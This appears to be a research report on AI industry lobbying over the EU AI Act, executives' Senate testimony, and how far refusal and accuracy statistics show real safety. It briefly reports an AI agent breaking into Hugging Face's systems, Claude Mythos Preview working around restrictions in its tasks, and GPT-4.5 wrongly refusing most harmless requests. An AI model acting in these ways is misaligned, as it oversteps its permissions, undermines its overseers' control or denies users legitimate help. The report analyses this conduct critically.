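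The drafters divided risks into systemic ones, which providers had to identify and reduce, and others, which providers only had to consider. Google and Microsoft asked the drafters, in identical wording, to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to the optional group, and the third draft did so. Providers would then have to examine the risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

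Companies fought hardest over copyright. An early draft required them to check datasets they obtained from others, but the third draft required only "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". A ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model was replaced by a promise to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. A participant from a non-profit said that the industry had also resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation, though far less strongly.

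The objections quoted from these papers were legal and economic. Google and Microsoft wrote that the draft Code went beyond the AI Act and would hamper innovation, and that its copyright measures would "reverse the burden of proof". Meta publicly made the same complaints about scope and innovation. In the passages the two groups published, no company argued that its existing safety framework made the Code's safety measures unnecessary.

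In July 2025, OpenAI cited its Preparedness Framework as a reason to sign the EU's Code of Practice, not as an argument against it. It wrote that the Code reinforced "industry-leading" measures it had already pioneered, such as the framework and its system cards. The announcement shows that OpenAI considered its practices compatible with the Code, but it is not evidence that OpenAI followed its framework.

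### Who signed and who refused

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). X signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it probably objected to the other chapters. Meta did not sign.

Accounts of Meta's refusal differ slightly. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that the company's top lobbyist had ruled out signing unless the text changed significantly. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote that Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before the final text existed. They argued that US companies were using refusal to pressure the drafters and to show support for the Trump administration, which opposed EU digital rules. This motive is their inference, and Meta's stated objections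 were to the Code's scope and its effect on innovation.

Meta still had to comply with the Act after refusing to sign the Code. Nemitz and Oueslati explained that a company that does not sign must show that its own methods meet the Act's requirements equally well, which may take more work. They also doubted companies' claims that new rules were unworkable. They wrote that Google once said it could not handle requests under Europe's "right to be forgotten", but now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year.

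Mistral's position had softened by March 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that Mensch considered the Act premature and too focused on technology but said it was "in a workable state". He saw the fragmented European market as a bigger problem.

### How far the campaigners' evidence goes

Corporate Europe Observatory's 2023 report drew on counts of registered meetings and on documents from freedom-of-information requests, including papers that companies had sent to the Swedish government. Of 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held that year, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. These figures show who had access, but not what anyone said or whether it changed the law.

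Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that Microsoft knew about the closed negotiations on the Act. Microsoft sent member states an updated paper, dated 13 October 2023, which argued that the Act should cover only the most capable foundation models. The press first reported the plan for tiers on 17 October. The timing supports the conclusion but does not show who told the company.

For the 2025 report, the two groups interviewed insiders and analysed confidential lobbying papers. They found that the Commission had invited model providers to dedicated workshops with the experts who led the drafting, while about 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. Those organisations took part in large online meetings, where they mostly submitted written questions and voted on them. Sources also said that the Commission had promised to share the minutes of the providers' workshops but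 never did.

A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, rejected the criticism. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* quotes him as saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had engaged "through the same channels". The second statement is hard to reconcile with workshops reserved for providers. There was a reasonable case for the workshops, since the Code was meant to govern those companies' work, and Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. Wavestone, one of the consultancies that helped organise the drafting, declined to discuss its tasks, citing client privacy. The report included no reply from Google, Microsoft or Meta.

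Several of the groups' sources were anonymous. The identical wording in the Google and Microsoft papers is good evidence that the companies coordinated or worked from a shared text, but weaker evidence that they caused the change on discrimination, because the drafters may have had other reasons for making it. The report describes the third draft of the Code, not the version that companies later signed.

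### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Over the same period, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses, most of which had been due in August 2026. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus moved these to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers had argued in 2023 that the EU should regulate uses and not models, but in 2026 the Commission was enforcing its rules for models while most of the rules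 for high-risk uses had yet to apply.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. The office sent one set, on safety, security and independent evaluation, to developers including makers of some of the most advanced models. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. In both sets, it asked for evidence of what the companies actually did, which the lobbying papers of 2023 had seldom supplied.

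In October, draft procedural rules proposed that any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, 2026). Two days after that report, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented incidents at AI labs as the first test of the new powers. In one such incident, in July, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Requests for information come before formal proceedings, and it is unclear whether the AI Office had opened such proceedings against any developer by the start of December 2026.

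## What did developers tell Congress about newer models, and what did they ask for?

In 2023, while technology companies were resisting the EU's rules for general-purpose models, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft asked the US Senate to regulate the most capable models. They praised their own safety work but told senators that the law should go further. By May 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft had come to oppose requiring government approval before a model's release. They argued that it would slow American companies in a race with China, and did not claim that newer models had become safe enough to release without it.

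### Altman's figures for GPT-4

Altman testified on 16 May 2023 before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. He wrote in his testimony that, in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5, refused to produce disallowed content more than 99% of the time, and was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content.

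Altman also said that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. Outside experts had looked for problems such as false information, hateful content and help with weapons, and the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had run a preliminary test of whether the model could carry out certain actions on its own. He acknowledged that OpenAI's models could still produce disallowed or inaccurate content, and that the company could not anticipate every abuse.

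Later in the same document, Altman called regulation of AI "essential". He wanted companies working on the most powerful models to have them tested internally and externally before release, and to publish the results. To ensure this, he asked the government to consider licensing or registration for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". He also proposed that a broad range of experts regularly update the safety standards, and that governments cooperate on licensing. Goldman (2025) recalled in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations* that he had also proposed a new federal agency to license and audit AI models.

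Altman gave the 82% figure in a passage on protecting children and the 40% figure in one on accuracy, and he did not connect either to this request. His threshold depended on what a model could do, so a capable enough model would have needed a licence even if it refused nearly every disallowed request. This was sensible, because people can get around refusals.

In his written testimony, Altman did not choose between licensing and registration, define the threshold or say whether GPT-4 was above it. A licensing authority can refuse permission, whereas a register may only record that a model exists. Congress could therefore have passed a fairly weak law and still given him much of what he asked for.

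### Amodei's warning about the next generation

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told senators on the same subcommittee on 25 July that the company had just launched Claude 2 after extensive testing (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei*). The model used several of Anthropic's safety techniques, including constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow an explicit set of principles. Amodei gave no figures comparing Claude 2 with an earlier model and described the company's measures as "still far from perfect".

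Amodei spent most of his testimony on models that did not yet exist. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. He suggested multiplying these rates, which gives growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year. He urged senators to write policy for the technology that would exist in two or three years, which might be "radically different".

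Amodei's main example was biology. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether language models could supply the specialised knowledge needed to cause biological harm, including steps that textbooks and Google do not explain. They found that current systems could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He expected a substantial risk that systems would fill in all of them within two to three years unless developers added safeguards.

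Amodei's claim was partly about model limits, but he used it to argue for urgent action. Outsiders could not easily assess the evidence because he described the results only in general terms and offered senators a private briefing. His forecast assumed that recent progress would continue.

Anthropic had responded to the study by training its models to answer dangerous biology requests less often and by building systems to detect users who made them. Amodei explained that such measures could not solve the problem alone, because someone could steal a model from a careful developer, build one from scratch, or adapt a powerful model that another company had released openly. Making one company's model safer would not prevent any of these, so his argument for regulation would have held even if Claude 2 had refused every dangerous request.

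Amodei asked Congress to require safety tests during training and before release. Anthropic and other companies had just promised the White House they would do this type of testing, but he wanted a law that covered all models and required them to pass before release. He warned that strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and said this might be necessary.

The proposal depended on good tests, and Amodei wrote that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy". An unreliable test could pass a dangerous model or block a harmless one. He therefore asked for public funding of research on measurement and suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, oversee the system.

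### Smith's case for licensing

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, testified on 12 September about a framework proposed by the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley. The framework included an independent body to license AI models. Quartz (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to pass legislation by the end of the year.

In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) made claims about Microsoft's practices but did not compare newer models with older ones. He cited the company's "rigorous testing" and wrote that it had gone beyond its commitments to the White House, for example by promising to follow NIST's framework for managing AI risks and to attest to this with its customers. But he considered the risks of the most capable models too important, and their scale "too unknowable", to leave to self-regulation alone.

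Smith told senators that most AI models did narrow tasks, such as translation, and needed no new legislation. He also wrote that relatively few AI systems yet controlled things like power grids or traffic in ways that required special safeguards. "But we shouldn't use that as an excuse for delay," he added, because capabilities were advancing quickly. A year later, opponents of SB 1047 argued the opposite from a similar premise, calling the bill's harms theoretical.

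Smith's requests were more detailed than Altman's. Developers of highly capable models would need a licence, which might require them to notify the government of large training runs, assess risks and let outside experts test the model. AI systems that ran critical infrastructure would need "safety brakes", meaning a way to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. Operators would have to test these brakes regularly. Smith compared them to the brakes that building codes require in lifts.

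In his spoken testimony, he told senators that licensing would stop a company from making a model available "until you pass through that gate", according to Quartz. KUOW, a Seattle-area public radio station, reported that he compared the process to aviation, in which the federal regulator certifies that a new Boeing aircraft is safe before an airline can buy it.

Microsoft had argued for less demanding rules in Europe. In its paper to EU legislators, dated the day before the hearing, it opposed mandatory use of independent experts. However, the EU rule would have covered every foundation model, while Smith's proposal would have covered only the most capable ones.

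Smith's plan could also have helped Microsoft commercially. It would have required developers of highly capable models to use licensed data centres, and Microsoft was a large data centre operator that could afford a licence. He did acknowledge that legislators needed to consider how licensing would affect openly released models.

### Former insiders dispute the assurances

On 17 September 2024, the same subcommittee heard from people who had left AI companies, including William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, and Helen Toner, a former member of its board. They challenged what OpenAI said about its practices but did not dispute its figures on refusals.

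Saunders said in his written testimony that OpenAI had repeatedly put speed of deployment ahead of rigour. He wrote that for long periods, security weaknesses would have allowed him or hundreds of other engineers to steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. In May 2023, Altman had told the subcommittee that OpenAI maintained "strict internal security controls". Saunders worked at OpenAI then, so his account is direct evidence against Altman's assurance, but he did not date the weaknesses, and they may not have existed when Altman testified.

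Saunders also pointed to o1, which OpenAI had released the week before. He called it the first system to show steps towards a biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Amodei had predicted this kind of change, though a tool that helps experts is less alarming than one that replaces them.

Toner testified that her time on the board had taught her how fragile a company's internal safeguards are when money is at stake. She had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and left the board after he returned, so she was not a neutral witness. But she and Saunders asked for measures that would let others check their claims, including outside testing or audits, more transparency and whistleblower protections.

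### What Altman and Smith said in May 2025

Altman and Smith returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee (official record in *Winning the AI Race*, 2025). The committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, opened by urging the US to regulate AI as lightly as it had regulated the early internet, and said that America "has to beat China".

Cruz asked how harmful it would be to the race if the US followed the EU and created a "heavy handed prior approval" process. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied. He said American companies needed computing power, algorithms and data, and that restrictions on any of them could lead people to use better products from elsewhere. Smith agreed, saying "preapproval requirements", including those of individual states, would "really slow innovation".

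Cruz's question misdescribed EU law, because the AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to get government approval before release. The process he described was closer to the licensing that Altman and Smith had supported in 2023. They may have meant to reject only broad, burdensome licensing, but neither man's answer made an exception for the most capable models. Brian Schatz, a Democrat, told the witnesses he did not think anyone on his side of the committee was proposing European-style preapproval.

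Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the US needed NIST to set standards. Altman replied, "I do not think we need it," but said it could be helpful. Smith said yes, and explained that NIST often adopts standards that others have created. Altman later said he was "nervous about standards being set too early" and would accept the government adopting them once the industry had worked out what they should be. In 2023, he had wanted the government to bring in outside experts from the start to help work out the standards.

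When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was sufficient, Altman said it was not and that "some policy is good", though he had become more afraid that it "could go too far". He also told Amy Klobuchar, another Democrat, that a risk-based approach to regulation made sense to him. His answer to Schatz shows that he did not want to leave everything to the industry, although IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote that he suggested the industry could be trusted to figure out standards and guardrails on its own.

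Altman used the example of boarding an aircraft to explain why people trust products they have not tested themselves. But passengers can rely on an aircraft partly because a regulator has certified it, as Smith had pointed out two years earlier when he argued for licensing. So the example supports approval before release better than it supports Altman's 2025 position.

The written statements focused on speed and infrastructure. Altman asked for more chips, data, energy and supercomputers. Smith asked for faster permits, a larger electrical grid, more research funding and export rules that would let American companies sell AI abroad. When asked to name in five words or fewer what he needed from government, he began with "More electricians." His written testimony did not mention the licensing or safety brakes he had recommended in 2023.

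### Safer models or competition with China?

Goldman noted that Altman's testimony lacked references to AI safety, compared with dozens in 2023. Altman did briefly address safety in his written statement. He wrote that AI would not reach its full potential unless it was safe and that new capabilities would create new risks, so OpenAI would "red-team relentlessly and lead the industry in transparency". He offered no evidence in the statement for this claim about company practice.

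Altman made one claim about newer models when Klobuchar asked about hallucinations, the false statements that models sometimes produce. She cited a recent New York Times report that hallucinations were getting worse and asked how OpenAI checked its models' output. Altman answered that they were "getting much better" and that the industry had made remarkable progress. He named no measure, model or test, so his answer was weaker evidence than the figures he had given in 2023. He didn't use this progress to argue against government approval.

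Altman and Smith gave competition as the reason for less regulation. Neither cited safer models as a reason in his written statement or in his answers to Cruz, Cantwell and Schatz. Altman said American models were the best in the world but their lead over China was "not a huge amount of time". Smith called it a close race and expected the winner to be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely.

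If the lead was that small, American companies could have lost customers abroad during a long approval process. The strength of this argument depended on how long approval would take, which neither man estimated in his answer to Cruz. Smith did give senators a figure for data centres, saying that a federal wetlands permit often took 18 to 24 months. A model licence might have taken much less time. OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before release, and a regulator could have done some of its work in that time.

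Developers had already raised competition as a concern in 2023. Amodei argued that year that protecting chips and models from adversaries would give the US "breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies". Smith told senators that countries that adopt new technologies quickly often do better than those that invent them, citing the printing press. He made much the same argument in 2025 using electricity, but in 2023 he had combined it with support for licensing.

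Altman's forecast for AI also suggested a need for more oversight by the standard he had set in 2023, when he wanted licensing or registration for models above a threshold of capabilities. He was confident that OpenAI would develop artificial general intelligence, which he loosely defined as a system able to tackle complex problems at human level in many fields, during President Trump's time in office. If models became that much more capable, more of them would cross such a threshold.

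The political setting had also changed. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) noted that another party was now in power. Axios (2025) described a dramatic shift in tone on Capitol Hill towards little or no regulation. OpenAI had also grown, and in January Altman had joined Trump to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure. Goldman reported that half of the OpenAI staff who had focused on long-term risks had left by mid-2024.

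OpenAI therefore had political and commercial reasons to change its position, but these facts do not prove that it acted on them. Altman explained the change by saying he had "learned more about how the world works". The subject of the hearing also affected what the witnesses said, since the 2023 hearings were about oversight and the 2025 hearing was about winning a race. The change is clearer for OpenAI and Microsoft than for the industry as a whole, because Anthropic did not testify in 2025.

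### The testimony compared

| Date | Witness | Safety claim | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to disallowed requests and 40% more likely to produce factual content | Consider licensing or registration above a capability threshold, with testing before release |
| 25 July 2023 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Claude 2 used new safety techniques that were "still far from perfect"; models could pose a serious biological risk within two to three years | Mandatory tests that models must pass before release, tighter security and funding for research on testing |
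| 12 September 2023 | Brad Smith, Microsoft | Microsoft tested rigorously, but self-regulation alone was not enough | Licences for highly capable models and the data centres that run them; safety brakes for critical infrastructure |
| 17 September 2024 | William Saunders and Helen Toner, formerly of OpenAI | OpenAI's internal safeguards were unreliable | Outside testing or audits, transparency and whistleblower protection |
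| 8 May 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | OpenAI tested "relentlessly"; hallucinations were "getting much better" | No European-style prior approval; standards developed by industry first; more infrastructure |
| 8 May 2025 | Brad Smith, Microsoft | The industry had become better at identifying harmful AI-generated content | Avoid approval requirements before release; faster permits, more training and research, and workable export rules |

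## How much did the figures on safer models show?

In 2023, Altman gave unusually specific figures for GPT-4. He said it was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to disallowed requests, refused them more than 99% of the time, and was 40% more likely to be factual. OpenAI's published tests support the claim that GPT-4 behaved better than GPT-3.5 on the questions OpenAI chose. They did not measure how many people would make harmful requests, or how much damage a more capable model could do when it failed to refuse.

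### The 82% and 99% figures

The 82% figure appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the model's system card. OpenAI tested its models on prompts it called "challenging", written to draw out unsafe or sensitive answers. One chart shows how often each model behaved incorrectly, and another shows how often OpenAI's automatic content filter, the Moderation API, flagged the answers.

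A relative reduction does not show how often either model failed. A fall from 50 failures per 100 requests to 9 is an 82% reduction, and so is a fall from 5 to 0.9. If the 82% and 99% figures came from the same test, GPT-4 answered fewer than 1% of the disallowed requests and GPT-3.5 answered fewer than about 5.6%, so GPT-3.5 would already have refused more than 94% of them. "82% less likely to respond" and "refuses 99% instead of 94%" could describe the same result, but the first sounds like a much bigger change.

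Altman gave no footnote for the 82% figure. He cited three pages of the system card for the 99% figure. Those pages appear to contain the charts but no sentence stating a 99% refusal rate, so he or his staff probably read the number off a chart.

In its account of these results, OpenAI does not say how many prompts the set contained, or whether people or software judged an answer "incorrect". The choice of judge matters because OpenAI had used a version of GPT-4 to judge answers during training. It compared each answer with a written rubric and classified it, for example as a proper refusal or as harmful content. Training then rewarded GPT-4 for refusing. If the test used similar prompts and a similar judge, a high score would partly show that GPT-4 had learned what the training judge rewarded.

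The choice of baseline could also have changed the result, because GPT-3.5 had more than one version. When OpenAI asked people which of two answers a user would have wanted, they preferred GPT-4 to one version on 70.2% of prompts and to the newer Turbo version on 61.1%.

OpenAI reported two related results that Altman left out. GPT-4 followed company policy 29% more often on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice. When OpenAI gave the models snippets of web text to continue, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. The toxicity result is easier to interpret than the 82% figure because OpenAI gave both rates and named a public dataset.

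Altman did tell senators that GPT-4 could still produce disallowed content. But the system card contained more specific warnings that he did not pass on:

- People could still get around the refusals with jailbreaks, and training against known ones had not fully solved the problem.
- OpenAI had designed and tested its safety measures mostly in English and from a US point of view, and had not thoroughly tested them in other languages.
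- Further training changed the model's behaviour, but the underlying capabilities, including the potential to generate harmful content, "remain latent".

The last warning was the most relevant to Altman's suggestion of licensing models by capability. The card also included examples of requests that an early version of GPT-4 answered and the released version usually refused. OpenAI wrote that it had cherry-picked these examples to illustrate types of harm. In one of them, the released model still wrote a sentence expressing dislike of Jewish people.

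### What "40% more likely" meant

OpenAI stated on its launch page for GPT-4 that the model scored 40% higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on "internal adversarial factuality evaluations". OpenAI wrote the questions in these evaluations to draw out false answers, and scored each answer on whether it agreed with a person's ideal answer.

The Technical Report gave the improvement as 19 percentage points. If this figure and the 40% figure describe the same test, GPT-3.5 scored about 47.5% and GPT-4 about 66.5%, because 19 is 40% of 47.5. GPT-4 would still have failed about a third of the questions. It would probably have done better on everyday questions, but the test did not measure how much better.

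Altman didn't mention that the figures came from OpenAI's own tests. Futurism quoted the launch page as attributing both the 82% and the 40% to "our internal evaluations". Altman's footnote referred senators to a page of the system card that appears to show a different test, TruthfulQA, which consists of 817 questions about common misconceptions. OpenAI reported that its measures against false statements had raised GPT-4's accuracy on that test to about 60%, from 30% for an earlier version.

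The same further training made GPT-4's stated confidence in its answers a much poorer guide to whether they were right. Before the training, its confidence had generally matched its chance of being right. OpenAI also warned that people check a model's answers less as they come to trust it, and that its mistakes become harder to spot as it improves. Users can therefore miss more of a model's errors as it becomes more accurate, even though it makes fewer.

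### Outside tests in 2023

GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 in one outside test, which came out eight weeks before Altman testified. NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites, asked both models to write about false claims. According to Axios' *GPT-4 readily spouts misinformation, study finds* (2023), GPT-4 was more likely than GPT-3.5 to spread misinformation when prompted. In one case, GPT-3.5 refused to write that a US government laboratory had created HIV, but GPT-4 wrote it.

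NewsGuard's result is compatible with OpenAI's. OpenAI tested whether the model answered questions correctly, while NewsGuard tested whether it would produce falsehoods on request. A model can give more correct answers and also produce convincing falsehoods more often when asked. NewsGuard's test was more relevant to a senator worried about propaganda.

The broadest early comparison of the two models, *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), came out in June 2023, too late for the hearing. It tested the March 2023 versions on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxic language, stereotypes, privacy and fairness. Most of the researchers worked at universities, but a few did the work at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor.

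The tests used ordinary prompts and prompts designed to mislead the models. On standard benchmarks, GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy. For instance, it was more likely to respond that it lacked information about recent events, and it performed better on text in unusual styles. Both models were also much less toxic than GPT-3, which had not had the same further training. These results support OpenAI's claim that its training worked.

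Under deliberately misleading instructions, GPT-4 often did worse than GPT-3.5, producing more toxic text and agreeing with stereotypes more often. With the most effective prompts, the estimated probability of toxic output rose to almost 100% for both models. Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 might be more vulnerable because it followed instructions more precisely, including harmful ones.

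DecodingTrust tested GPT-4 with prompts chosen to expose weaknesses and did not estimate how often real users would send similar ones, so it did not show that GPT-4 was more dangerous overall. But people who want to cause serious harm are more likely than ordinary users to try such prompts. GPT-4's performance under attack therefore mattered more than its average performance for a rule against deliberate misuse.

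These tests are now mainly of historical interest. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of research workshops on trustworthy language models, describes DecodingTrust as one of the first broad evaluations of proprietary models and calls such benchmarks snapshots in time.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

A developer can report a rising safety score without doing any safety work if the test mostly rewards general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated how often this happens. The title is their term for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

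The researchers first combined each model's results on 12 benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into one capability score. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the single scale on which the models differ most. That scale accounted for about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and the researchers treated anything below 40% as low. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

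| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Unequal treatment of groups in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Confidence that matches accuracy | RMS calibration error | 20.1% (with accuracy) |
| Avoiding harmful or power-seeking actions in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
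| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |

The researchers scored every test so that a higher number meant a safer model. The negative correlations therefore mean that more capable models tended to behave worse. For example, more capable models were more inclined to repeat a user's opinions back, although they also knew more about ethics.

The high correlation for TruthfulQA makes factual accuracy weaker evidence of safety work, because a larger model trained on more data will usually get more facts right anyway. But a correlation across many models cannot show why a particular model improved. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before training on human feedback, and much better afterwards. If so, most of that gain came from further training rather than greater scale, although OpenAI had not checked whether its feedback data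 contained questions from the test.

The finding is less relevant to the 82% reduction, because OpenAI attributed that reduction to training aimed specifically at refusals, and greater knowledge does not necessarily make a model refuse more often.

Ren and colleagues also found that Google DeepMind had used an unsuitable test, reporting results on one part of a bias benchmark as a safety measure. That part had a 76.8% correlation with capability, and the benchmark's creators had included it only as a comparison for the questions that measured bias. A low correlation shows only that a benchmark measures something other than general ability, and the researchers pointed out that this does not make the benchmark good.

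### Refusals and errors in later models

By 2025, refusal rates near 99% were little help in telling which model was safer. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes a test with requests that combined text and images. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers 99% of the time, and o1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, did so 96% of the time. OpenAI also measured how often the models answered harmless requests, which was 96% of the time for o1, 48% for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4.5.

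GPT-4.5 looked slightly safer than o1 when judged only on refusals of harmful requests, but it also wrongly refused more than two-thirds of the harmless requests. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the first measure and be useless. In his testimony, Altman gave senators only the first kind of figure.

Factual accuracy did not improve steadily either. IBTimes' *OpenAI's Latest ChatGPT AI Models Are Smarter, But They Hallucinate More* reported that on a test about public figures, OpenAI's o3 gave false information in 33% of its answers, twice the rate of the older o1, and the smaller o4-mini did so in 48%. Given these results, Altman's assurance to senators in May 2025 that hallucinations were "getting much better" looks too general.

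GPT-5, which followed that summer, made fewer major factual errors. OpenAI tested answers to real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on, and found at least one major false claim in 4.8% of answers from the reasoning version of GPT-5, compared with 22.0% for o3 and 20.6% for GPT-4o. Although o3 was newer than GPT-4o, it made major errors slightly more often. These results can't be compared directly with those on public figures, because the tests differed.

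In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models, which OpenAI (2025) called the first exercise of its kind. Anthropic used one of its own models to hold thousands of simulated conversations with OpenAI's. It found that o3 often did as well as or better than Anthropic's best public models, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse. According to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*, those three were the most likely to comply with malicious requests, including some about terrorism and biological weapons.

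OpenAI had released o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 within days of one another, yet they were not equally safe, so a figure for one model does not describe a company's whole range. The exercise was better evidence than a company's report on itself because each company let a competitor examine its models using different tests. Still, both companies had a commercial interest in the comparison, and simulated conversations may differ from real ones.

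### Why fewer failures can mean more harm

A refusal rate measures only one of the things that determine how much harm a model does. A rough formula is:

**expected harm ≈ number of harmful requests × failure rate × average severity**

The failure rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Severity is the average damage an answer causes, which depends on how much the answer helps someone beyond what they could have found elsewhere.

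Suppose an older model receives 100,000 harmful requests in a month and answers 5.6% of them, the upper limit implied by Altman's figures for GPT-3.5, so it gives 5,600 harmful answers. A newer model answers only 1%, but it is so popular that it receives a million harmful requests and gives 10,000 harmful answers. With these invented numbers of requests, the newer model gives 79% more harmful answers even though its failure rate is 82% lower.

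| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failure rate | 5.6% | 1% |
| Harmful answers | 5,600 | 10,000 |

In this example, the improvement reduces the number of harmful answers only if requests grow less than 5.6-fold. If the number of requests stays the same, total harm falls only if the damage from each harmful answer grows by less than that same factor.

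Neither OpenAI's report nor Altman's testimony gave the number of harmful requests, so nobody can use them to calculate whether GPT-4 caused more harm than GPT-3.5. But the number of harmful requests and the harm each answer could do were both probably rising. Altman told senators that ChatGPT had gone from unknown to "a household name" in six months. The system card reported that expert testers researching weapons worked faster with GPT-4 than with search engines, in some cases by several hours. OpenAI cautioned that the model alone was not enough to make a weapon, and that its answers were often vague or wrong. It also expected GPT-4 to be better than GPT-3 at producing misleading content aimed at particular people.

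A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests may also help more than 1% of the people who make them, because people can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, so the chance could be lower if the model refuses the same request every time, or higher if the user learns from each refusal. Developers can also ban users who keep trying, as OpenAI did in severe cases.

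By the same formula, cutting the failure rate by 82% would prevent 82% of the harm if the users and capabilities stayed the same. In the example, the newer model would have given 56,000 harmful answers if it had failed as often as the older one. The training would have prevented 46,000 of these, even though the total rose.

### Better behaviour and higher risk in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 reports on its own models describe the same combination. They mainly cover alignment, meaning how well a model's goals and conduct match what its developers intended. They assess the danger that the model itself takes harmful actions, for example while working on a company's software, rather than the danger that it answers a harmful request. In the formula, the number of tasks the model carries out on its own replaces the number of harmful requests.

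Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, is the clearest case. In the system card, as quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released "on essentially every dimension we can measure", but also said that it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any model we have released ...".

Anthropic explained the apparent contradiction in a separate risk report. Mythos Preview was much more capable than any earlier model, and people used it more autonomously. Its skill in software engineering and cybersecurity made it better at working around restrictions, and it sometimes took worrying actions to get past obstacles in its tasks. In terms of the formula, Mythos Preview misbehaved less often, but it had more opportunities to misbehave and could do more damage when it did.

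| Model | Anthropic's findings on the model | Anthropic's rating of overall alignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No sign of dangerous, coherent goals | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Best-aligned model so far; much more capable than earlier ones | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Better aligned than Opus 4.7 on most measures; similar to Mythos Preview | Unchanged since Mythos Preview |
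| Claude Sonnet 5 | The most capable Sonnet model, but less capable than the larger Claude models | Very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| Claude Opus 5 | No new worrying alignment properties; no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |

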